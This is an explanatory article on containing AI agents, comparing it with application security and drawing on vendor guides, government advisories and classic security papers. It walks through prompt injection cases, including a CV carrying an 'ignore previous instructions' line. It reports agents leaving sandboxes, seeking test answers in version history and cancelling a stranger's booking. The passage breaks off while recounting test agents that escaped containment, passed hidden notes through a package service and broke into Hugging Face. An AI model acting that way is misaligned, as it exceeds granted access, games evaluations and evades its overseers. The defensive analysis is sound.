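# Agent containment: limiting what AI agents can do, and how this differs from application security

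## What does it mean to contain an AI agent?

Agent containment is the computer security practice of limiting what an AI agent can reach, change and disclose, whatever the agent tries to do. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps, without a person deciding each one. Agents need access to files, accounts and networks to write code, sort email, process invoices and browse the web, and containment enforces limits on that access. Most of the ideas behind it are about fifty years old. Containment differs from alignment, which is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Alignment makes a harmful action less likely, while containment prevents the agent from completing it or keeps the damage small.

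### The parts of an agent

On its own, a language model can only read and produce text. To open a file or send a message, it needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its context (everything the model reads before producing its next output), its tools and the machine where its code runs. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also lists keeping the agent's state and resuming its work as functions of the harness.

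Tools are functions that the harness runs at the model's request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. Many tools need a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves identity or grants access to a system. The execution environment is the laptop or server where the work happens. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and networks available to the code inside it. An agent can have a harness without a sandbox, or a sandbox without a harness.

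There is no standard vocabulary for the parts of an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides an agentic system into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four layers: model, harness, tools and environment. Both treat the model as one part among several, and Anthropic warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can expose even a well-trained model to attack.

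### A coding agent fixes a parser bug

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulties of containing an agent. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that turns raw input into structured data. The code is in a private repository, a shared store of source files and their history. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for other people to review before it joins the main code. It is not allowed to bypass security controls or put code into production, the company's live systems.

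*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and breaks the loop into steps. The harness first assembles a prompt from the request, the session so far, any stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces output. If that includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to a list of messages, and the model reads the whole list again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the number of steps reaches a fixed limit.

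For the parser bug, the model might output a request to list the files, then requests to read the parser's source and the failing test. It then outputs a request for the harness to write a changed file and run the tests again. Two tests fail, the model revises the change, and the tests pass. Finally, the model outputs a call to open the draft pull request, which the harness carries out using a credential for the code-hosting service. Throughout, the model produces only text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions on the repository. Containment happens in that software and in the operating system and network beneath it.

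The loop also has a built-in weakness: file contents, test output and web pages all land in the same list of messages as the developer's request. Suppose, as OpenAI does, that some text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. This is prompt injection, text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The model may or may not comply. OpenAI considers instructions to the model a weak defence on their own and puts the weight elsewhere:

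- Policies on packages and on the repository block the unsafe changes.
- The agent's authority covers proposing a fix and stops short of merging one into the main code.
- Egress controls, which limit the outbound network connections that an agent or its code can make, help to hold in anything it tries to send out.
- Logs let the security team investigate the attempt.

The agent can still waste an afternoon or propose a bad change. It cannot get the change into production by itself.

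### Limiting ability and watching behaviour

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two broad ways to limit the damage an agent can do. With supervision, a person (or, increasingly, a second model) checks what the agent is about to do and stops it if the action looks wrong. With containment, engineers restrict what the agent is able to do. For the parser bug, supervision means that a developer reads each command before it runs. Containment means giving the agent a credential that does not permit merging and a network allowlist, which blocks every destination not on the list.

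An approval step gives no protection when a tired developer approves a bad command, and a classifier gives none when it misses an attack. If the agent's credential doesn't permit merging, the agent still can't use it to merge code in either case, however persuasive the text in the repository was.

Containment and supervision overlap in practice. When a code host blocks any change that a second person hasn't approved, the block contains the agent, and the person reviewing the change supervises it. The agent cannot skip the review, but the rule guarantees only that someone makes a decision, so a reviewer who skims can still let a harmful change through.

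A tight boundary makes it safer to give an agent some freedom inside it. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made container set-up for its coding agent, Claude Code, so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action. But tightening the boundary can also make an agent less useful, and a coding agent that can reach nothing is perfectly contained but can't fix any code.

### Three sources of risk, three places to defend

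Anthropic groups the risks by source. In user misuse, someone directs the agent to do harm, whether out of malice, out of carelessness or to get around an annoying check. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attackers work through the tools, files or network the agent uses, with prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Anthropic doubts that models will necessarily misbehave less as they improve. Stronger models misread situations less often and make fewer obvious errors, but they are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen its own models leave a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

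All three sources can lead to the same act, such as switching off a failing security test. A developer who is late for a release may tell the agent to do it, the agent may do it unprompted because it was told to get the tests passing, or a comment planted in the repository may contain the instruction. A defence that depends on spotting bad intent has to solve a different problem in each case, and it has little to detect in the first, because the instruction comes from the legitimate user. A repository rule that blocks any change to the security tests without the security team's agreement works the same way in all three.

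According to Anthropic, developers can place defences in the environment, the model and the external content that the agent can reach. Defences in the environment include sandboxes, virtual machines, file boundaries and egress controls. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract it from there. At the model level, developers use training, system prompts (the standing instructions that come before any user's request) and classifiers that flag suspicious material.

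Companies most easily neglect external content, because auditing a connector doesn't audit the data that passes through it. A company can check every line of the software that links its agent to a code host, and that software will still deliver a poisoned README file into the model's context. Scanning what tools return helps somewhat, as does limiting what each tool may do. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to live systems.

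Remedies for external content include permissions, which belong to the environment, and scanning, which is mostly done by models, so it is cleaner to divide controls into just two layers. The environment layer consists of limits that the surrounding system enforces. The model layer consists of training, prompts and classifiers that shape what the model tends to do. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, draws a similar line between deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, and probabilistic ones, which work most of the time. The report says that a prompt injection that does little harm inside a tight sandbox with narrow tool permissions could lead to stolen data or altered systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. Deterministic controls can still be wrong,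 since a badly written rule fails every time it is applied.

### How far the coding agent can reach

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have worked. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

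OpenAI's guide does not work these out for the coding agent, but the example's rules determine most of the answer. The table compares a deployment that follows those rules with a careless one, in which the developer starts the agent on a laptop and gives it all of their own access.

| Measure | Deployment with the controls in place | Careless deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | One repository, the approved tests, the code host, an approved source of packages | The whole laptop and its stored credentials, every repository the developer can change, the open internet |
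| Effective blast radius | Wasted time, a spoiled working copy, a harmful proposal that a reviewer might accept | Leaked source code and credentials, damage to other projects, a bad release |
| Maximum completed effect | A draft pull request | Publishing the company's code, or putting a change into production |

The entry "A draft pull request" depends heavily on the network limits. Reading private source code is easy to leave out of the count because it changes nothing in any system, but nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. An agent that can read the code and also reach an arbitrary website can disclose it without anyone deciding that it should, even if its right to merge is tightly restricted. OpenAI raises the same difficulty with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a message goes out limits what the agent can send, but it does not undo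 the sensitive read or close other permitted paths.

Tests call for the same suspicion, because running a test means running code. If the machine that runs the tests also holds a key to the production database, the agent can reach that database regardless of the task description.

A network allowlist shrinks the surface an agent can reach, while a rule against unreviewed merges shrinks only the blast radius, because the agent can still call the merge function but the call is refused. A deployment can therefore combine a wide reachable surface with a small blast radius, but it then depends on every control in between, and each one that fails can enlarge the blast radius.

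### Probability times damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The standard way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability of failure × damage from a failure

In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure that would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 a year. A better model halves the chance to 1%, so the company connects the agent to three times as many systems. If the damage from a failure also triples, to $300,000, the expected loss rises to 0.01 × $300,000 = $3,000 a year, even though failures are half as likely. To bring it back to $2,000, the company could reduce the chance of failure to a third of the original 2%, or keep the same model and enforce a boundary that limits the damage from any one failure to $200,000.

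A year before its article, Anthropic would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance of failure, but the theoretical blast radius has kept growing. When the company judged it too high, it held the model back, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

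The arithmetic oversimplifies in two ways. First, when someone is attacking a model, its probability of failure depends partly on how persistent the attacker is. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Second, an average doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. A company might survive a thousand small mistakes but be bankrupted by a single leak with the same expected cost. Both are reasons to set a hard limit on damage. Estimating the damage also takes guesswork, but it doesn't require forecasting how often the model will go wrong.

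### Where the ideas come from

How to run a program that one has reason to distrust is an old problem. In the early 1970s, computers were expensive and many people shared each one. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. Existing defences focused on keeping outsiders out, but the panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs. A hijacked agent with valid credentials fits this description fairly well.

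Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel judged that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. Its memory check was off while most of the operating system's own code ran, even when that code was acting for a user, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify.

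A language model is a poor choice for enforcing access policy. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model which correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still lets an attacker exploit the other 1%, and that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy. Pirch and colleagues accordingly treat the model as an untrusted user when they map an agent onto an operating system. The tools are the system calls, through which a user's programs request services, and the software running the agent is the kernel, the privileged core that grants or refuses those requests.

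Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked the question closest to agent containment. He wanted to know how a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by somebody else, can be sure that the service passes nothing on to its owner. Leaks generally leave no evidence, whereas a service that does its job badly at least produces wrong outputs. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he thought that rule "quite impractical". Where blocking a covert channel wasn't feasible, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

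Lampson also remarked that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that others can impose when it runs. Containment differs from alignment in the same way, since alignment is a property of the agent itself. Lampson's legitimate channels are harder to restrict for agents. He estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted format could leak only a few bits or tens of bits, whereas a pull request, which is also a legitimate channel, is designed to carry thousands of words.

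In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gathered the field's experience into eight design principles, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how to build a large system without flaws. Several are now everyday rules for agents:

- Least privilege: every program and person gets only the access the task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error.
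- Fail-safe defaults: access depends on explicit permission, and the default is refusal. Every allowlist follows this principle.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, a lock needs two keys. Letting the agent propose a change and a person merge it is an application.

The remaining four are to keep the mechanism small, to avoid relying on a secret design, to share as little machinery as possible between users, and to make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly without thinking. Saltzer and Schroeder called this last one psychological acceptability, and it still applies. OpenAI similarly warns companies that agent controls that make legitimate work difficult push people towards tools that nobody governs.

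### Who contains what

Few organisations run every part of an agent. In the parser bug example, the model may run in a provider's data centre and the harness on the developer's laptop, while a code-hosting company may store the repository. OpenAI assigns the duties according to who operates each part.

If the enterprise runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the execution environment, including the sandbox, as well as the credentials and access controls. The provider runs the model and processes the data sent to it. Some private source code still leaves the company in the prompts, because the model has to read code to fix it.

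If the provider operates the platform and the harness, it takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers isolated from one another. The enterprise still decides who may start the agent, which repositories it may open, how much authority it gets and when a person must approve. The platform that stores a credential must protect it, while the enterprise must keep the access it grants narrow. Mixed arrangements cause the most confusion, such as when a provider's remote harness sends requests to a gateway inside the company's own network. Under OpenAI's rule, customers remain responsible for gateways they manage, even when a remote agent starts the request.

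The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for containment among more parties. Model developers work on the model's resistance to prompt injection, and deployers sandbox, restrict and monitor the agent. Makers of tools and harnesses supply components that others build into their systems. Outside services such as merchants and host sites may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has. Users decide which permissions to grant, and the Forum points out that the potential damage scales directly with those permissions. For example, the developer with the parser bug could undo many of the company's precautions by starting the agent from an administrator's account.

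Suppliers proposed both schemes, and both leave the customer with a lot to do. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. Whoever's interest it serves, this division has a practical basis, because only the company using the agent knows, for example, that a particular parser feeds the payroll, and only the model's developer can retrain the model. The division works least well for a person who installs an agent at home, since that person is deployer, user and security department at once and in practice relies on the default settings for containment.

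## How does containing an agent differ from securing an application?

Application security means making a program do only what its developers intended, even when someone sends it hostile input. For example, the developers of a conventional program that pays a company's invoices avoid known kinds of flaw in the code and validate every input, so that a date field accepts only dates. The program authenticates users (confirms who they are) before they can approve a payment. When someone finds a flaw, the developers issue a patch. Before each release, testers compare the program's behaviour with a specification, a written description of what it should do.

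An agent still needs all of this, because its harness, tools and servers are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. But these practices rest on assumptions about the program:

- Its developers fix in advance the paths it can take.
- It can keep instructions apart from data.
- A valid credential implies an authorised action.
- The adversary is outside.
- The same input gives the same behaviour.

None of these assumptions was ever perfectly true. They are close enough to true to rely on for most applications, but each fails to some degree for agents.

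### Nobody writes the agent's path in advance

A reviewer can read the invoice program's code and list every circumstance in which it sends a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app is similarly predictable. It performs a fixed set of tasks, its developer picks the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no developer who picks permissions for a fixed set of tasks, and no code that shows which permissions it needs. The model can carry out so many different tasks that it is in effect every possible program, and the only description of the current task is the user's request.

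Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody can write this policy before the request arrives. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent's permissions should change again. The system could wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is safe but throws away what the agent has learned. Or it could adjust the policy while the context still holds text from the issue page, which an attacker may have written. They treat doing this securely as an open research problem.

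A company therefore learns less from code review than it used to. An auditor can check every line of the harness and still not know which actions the model will request. But the auditor can list the actions that the harness and its credentials permit, and that list is more useful for containment than a list of what the model will request.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

Many serious software flaws arise when a program treats data as instructions. One example is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the invoice program looks up a supplier by pasting whatever the user types into an SQL query. A user who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

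Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure from that alone. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with its records, so nothing in the name can change the query's structure.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. In one example, a recruiter's system prompts a model to score CVs against a job's requirements and adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

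A language model can't receive the instructions and the CV separately, as the database can. It receives both in a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, or train the model to give priority to text outside the markers. Both make attacks harder, but the effect of the markers depends on what the model has learned, and no fixed rule enforces it. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

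Another obstacle would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data. A database doesn't need to understand a supplier's name, but an agent has to understand what it reads and often should act on it. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is supposed to change how the agent uses the tool. They compare this with web browsers, which load scripts from other sites while a page is open. This is manageable because browsers can identify the address each script came from and restrict what it does. The origin of an instruction in a model's context is hard to establish, and the restrictions are missing or unreliable.

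Data could still influence a model that never obeyed instructions found in it. For example, if a tool's description contains misleading examples, the model may copy the wrong values from them into its next call. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that separating instructions from data would stop many prompt injections but probably not all.

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the company's machines. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

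Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only make attacks on a language model rarer and less damaging. Designers should assume that a successful prompt injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the model can call, and should consider another technology if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This is a judgement about how current models work, and David C describes it only as likely. Some researchers have restored part of the separation outside the model, for instance by locking the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. SQL injection caused breaches for a decade after the technique was well known, until safer defaults made it rare. A similar wave of prompt injection attacks would be harder to end, because developers do not yet have a complete fix to adopt.

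### The invoice agent and the expiring subscription

In an ordinary application, the server checks who is calling and whether that account may use the function. If both checks pass, the server performs the action. This works well enough when a person presses a button that does only one thing. OpenAI uses an invoice workflow to show where this approach fails for agents.

An employee handling an invoice checks it against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices odd details, and decides whether to proceed or ask. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

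Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone with authority. The conventional program stops because the renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would prevent delays to the invoices and attempt the payment. The payment system may permit both the vendor and the amount, so every check passes. But the renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody assigned the agent to sign contracts.

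The employee in OpenAI's example is somewhat idealised, since many people would renew the subscription and mention it later. The program stopped only because it couldn't do anything else, but this was still a useful limit that nobody had to specify. An agent with the same credentials lacks that limit, so the company has to state it and enforce it outside the model. OpenAI recommends giving an agent authority that covers only the assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. In this case, the payment service could refuse any payment that doesn't match a purchase order someone else has approved.

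The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, describes a similar case from Australia (CoSAI, 2026). A consumer's agent, built on Claude, was booking a gym class when it cancelled a stranger's reservation without anyone asking it to. It could do this because the gym's booking interface did not check whose reservation a caller was cancelling. The agent had legitimate access to the interface, so an isolation boundary would not have stopped it. The missing check was an ordinary application flaw with a conventional fix, but a customer using the gym's own app would probably never have found it.

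Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential records and send email could leak the records. Lampson raised concerns about leaks through permitted channels in 1973. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) lists the ability to combine actions among the properties that set agents apart from plain language models, but goes too far in claiming that the resulting threats have no direct analogue in traditional software security. An agent's combinations are harder to list in advance, though, because the model chooses them as it works.

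### An adversary with legitimate access

Logins and firewalls mainly keep outsiders out. Anderson's panel already considered that protection insufficient in 1972, and the problem is more pressing with agents because companies routinely give them valid access.

CoSAI argues that the right threat model for an agent is the insider threat, because the agent can read a company's secrets, change its code and use both skilfully. CoSAI defines "insider" by capability and access, regardless of intent, so the term covers an agent that works around a control to finish its task as well as one that an attacker has taken over. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker can use a compromised agent's legitimate access to extract data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

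The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that an agent could pursue misaligned objectives from inside the perimeter. Perimeter defences would not block it, because its access is authorised. The institute overstates the problem when it calls such an agent entirely invisible to conventional detection. Logs kept where the agent cannot tamper with them would still record what it did, although someone would have to recognise that those actions were wrong.

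An agent can also cause the same harm as an attacker when no attacker is involved. Researchers at Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argue that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

The insider model, which compares agents to employees, is a good guide to how much damage to plan for but a poor guide to day-to-day management. According to SC Media, McDaniel argued at the Black Hat security conference that people govern agents wrongly because they treat them like humans. Companies give agents access keys, much as they give people passwords, without checking what the agent is trying to do. OpenAI likewise advises companies to give agents identities distinct from those of their staff. Employers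 also rely on contracts, dismissal and prosecution to deter dishonest employees, none of which deters software.

### The same prompt can lead to different actions

Traditional application security assumes that the same input produces the same output, according to SC Media's *AI agents have forced an infrastructure rethink*. Testers depend on this. If an invoice program rejects a duplicate invoice today, it should reject it again tomorrow unless someone has changed the code or data.

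Agents may respond to identical prompts with different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the rest of its context, and changes in its surroundings. Only the randomness strictly breaks the assumption that the same input produces the same output. In the other two cases the full input was different, but a tester who looks only at the prompt can't see that.

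In a small test described in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Goel, who works at Microsoft, built a simple agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave it five tools. He ran it through four risky scenarios, ten times each without safeguards. In one scenario, the agent needed only to read and write files, but it also had a tool that could run any command. It used that tool in 40% of the runs, so a single test would have had a 60% chance of missing the problem.

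Rarer failures are much harder to catch. If an agent goes wrong with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then

probability of *n* clean runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, 100 tests in a row will all pass about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes 299 tests to bring that probability below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the situation tested, and an attacker can choose a different one. The six agencies add that small changes in wording can affect evaluation results and that models may behave differently during evaluation. Both are reasons to trust a clean record less than the calculation suggests.

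Much of a containment boundary is ordinary deterministic software, so conventional testing still suits it. For example, a network allowlist blocks a forbidden connection however the model came to request it, and testers can confirm this by attempting the connection themselves, without running a model. BSA, a software trade group, told the US government that non-deterministic behaviour makes agents hard to control with rule-based security controls, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is true of rules that try to anticipate each of the agent's steps, but too broad as a claim about all rule-based controls.

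The table compares the two disciplines.

| | Securing an application | Containing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object protected | The application and its data | Everything the agent can reach, including other people's systems |
| Adversary | Mainly an outsider who sends hostile input or steals an account | The author of a hostile text, a careless or malicious user, or the agent itself |
| Unit of control | A request to a function | An action, judged against the task it is meant to serve |
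| Test method | Comparison with a specification | Repeated runs and adaptive attacks on the agent, with direct tests of the boundary |
| Typical failure | A bug lets someone do what the developers meant to forbid | Permitted actions produce a result that nobody authorised |

### The case that little is new

A sceptic could accept all of these differences and still doubt that agents need much new security. To carry out an agent's action, a program still has to read a file, open a network connection or start a process. Operating systems have restricted these operations for decades, regardless of why a program requests them, and the same checks apply whether a person, a script or a language model chose the command.

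Anthropic's experience supports the sceptic. The virtual machine software and sandboxing tools it adopted, which others had hardened against attack for years, have been dependable, but a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Before launching code execution in its Claude chat product, the company mostly did traditional security work, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to one another.

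Goel also finds that many risks of agents in the cloud come from tools with too much privilege and from authority that agents inherit from their surroundings, rather than from novel vulnerabilities. In one of his scenarios, credentials were stored in the settings of the machine where the agent ran, and the agent accessed them in every run without safeguards. Storing them there would be bad practice for a conventional program too.

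Even manipulation through language is a familiar security problem. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher phished an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude followed it. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done so too.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats agent security as part of computer security, a field with long experience of powerful attackers, and proposes hardening the whole system even though some of its parts are unreliable. According to the paper, three mechanisms should eliminate a large fraction of attacks: provable separation of instructions from data, verifiable least-privilege policies, and control over where information flows.

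The sceptic is largely right about how to enforce limits, but deciding which limits to enforce is harder. An operating system can restrict a browser to a gym's website, but it cannot tell whether a click there books a class or cancels a stranger's place. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that policies written in terms of clicks and keystrokes are close to meaningless. They describe a research system called ceLLMate that applies rules to the web messages the clicks produce, where the meaning is clearer. ceLLMate depends on information from the people who built the website, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to derive the right rules from a user's request.

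The research programme also depends on problems that its authors acknowledge are unsolved. One is provably separating instructions from data, which David C doubts language models can do. If he is right, the familiar mechanisms can limit the damage from prompt injection but can't remove the cause.

According to CoSAI, when the limits of their environment stand between them and a goal, capable agents explore those limits without being instructed to. Conventional malware can also probe a sandbox for weaknesses, but someone has to write the method into it beforehand. Containing agents therefore requires better sandboxes and closer monitoring, which are both established kinds of security work.

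### What official and industry bodies recommend

The six agencies mostly treat agent security as an extension of ordinary IT security. In the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, they write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks instead of as a separate discipline. Their prerequisites for deploying agents would suit almost any application: strong authentication, least privilege, short-lived credentials, encryption, supplier checks and rehearsed incident plans.

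One item on the list, which tells organisations to use only components that the owner fully understands, fits agents badly because the same guidance elsewhere describes their decision-making as opaque. The agencies also consider agents harder to secure than traditional digital systems. They recommend agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which is a severe restriction for a technology that is said to fit existing frameworks.

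In January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US national standards agency, opened a public consultation with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 500 responses, according to *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), a presentation from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre.

In May, CAISI published its analysis of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found equally wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. The respondents chose to reply, and many had products or policies to promote, so the analysis is better evidence of what the field believes than of whether those beliefs are correct.

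Within that agreement, sources differ in how much they stress what is new. CNAS, a Washington think tank, told CAISI that many of the underlying questions are not new, but that agents also bring distinct challenges because they interpret instructions, while traditional software executes predefined ones. The Frontier Model Forum sees a new class of challenges, chiefly agents taking misaligned actions, that existing frameworks were not designed to address. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body, calls agent security "fundamentally different" in many ways from past challenges.

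NIST is leaning towards adapting its existing security controls for agents. NCCoE says the responses will inform an overlay to SP 800-53, NIST's standard catalogue of security controls. An overlay adjusts the catalogue for a particular kind of system, so organisations that already use it would not have to start again. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is also holding sessions on what prevents healthcare, finance and education from adopting agents.

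OWASP, a community project known for its lists of the most serious risks to web applications, now has a list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. The six agencies refer readers to this list and to OWASP's separate lists for web applications and language models. They caution that frameworks centred on language models may miss attacks specific to agents, which is a good reason for a separate list. The security firm Packetlabs recommends starting with the agentic list. Its *Old Bugs, New Brains* also advises "least agency", meaning that a company should not give software autonomy that the task doesn't require. If a fixed script can file the invoices, using it avoids the need to contain an agent.

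### Principles that carry over

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that applying classical security principles to agents is new, but the principles themselves are not. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view because it treats agents as hybrids of language models and traditional software, and these hybrids inherit the concerns that motivated the principles.

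All of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles except least privilege and complete mediation apply to agents unchanged. Refusing access by default, for example, does not require anyone to predict what a program will do, so it works as well for an agent as for the invoice program. The software around the model needs secure coding, patching, authentication and encryption as much as before.

Least privilege and complete mediation remain valid but take more work. The minimum permissions an agent needs change with every task, so a set chosen at installation will usually be too broad or too narrow. Complete mediation achieves little if the check on each access leaves out relevant facts. As CoSAI notes, a monitor that checked only whether the gym agent could call the booking interface would still have let it cancel the stranger's class, because the monitor would not have checked whose reservation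 it was.

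## What do autonomy and machine speed change?

A gym agent that cancels one stranger's class does a small amount of harm, and the gym can put it right the same afternoon. But agents can also run for days without supervision, carry on after a refusal, and work in their thousands. This changes four things, and each weakens a defence that works tolerably well against people:

- Actions come faster than people can review them, which weakens approval steps and manual incident response.
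- Agents persist when blocked, which weakens any barrier that relies on an intruder giving up.
- Many agents work in parallel and share discoveries, which weakens the isolation of each one.
- Individually permitted actions combine into a harmful sequence, which weakens checks on single actions.

The best evidence for all four comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side, and the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces its summary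 in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### A hacking test in a closed environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent must use a particular vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI switches off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products so that it can measure the model's full ability.

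METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, and did not intend to release it. The other 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent worked in its own container, a sandbox that separates a program and its files from others on the same machine. OpenAI intended the agents to have no direct internet connection and no contact with one another. They still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Every agent could connect to Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them.

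### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent stored a note there to ask whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

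By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time.

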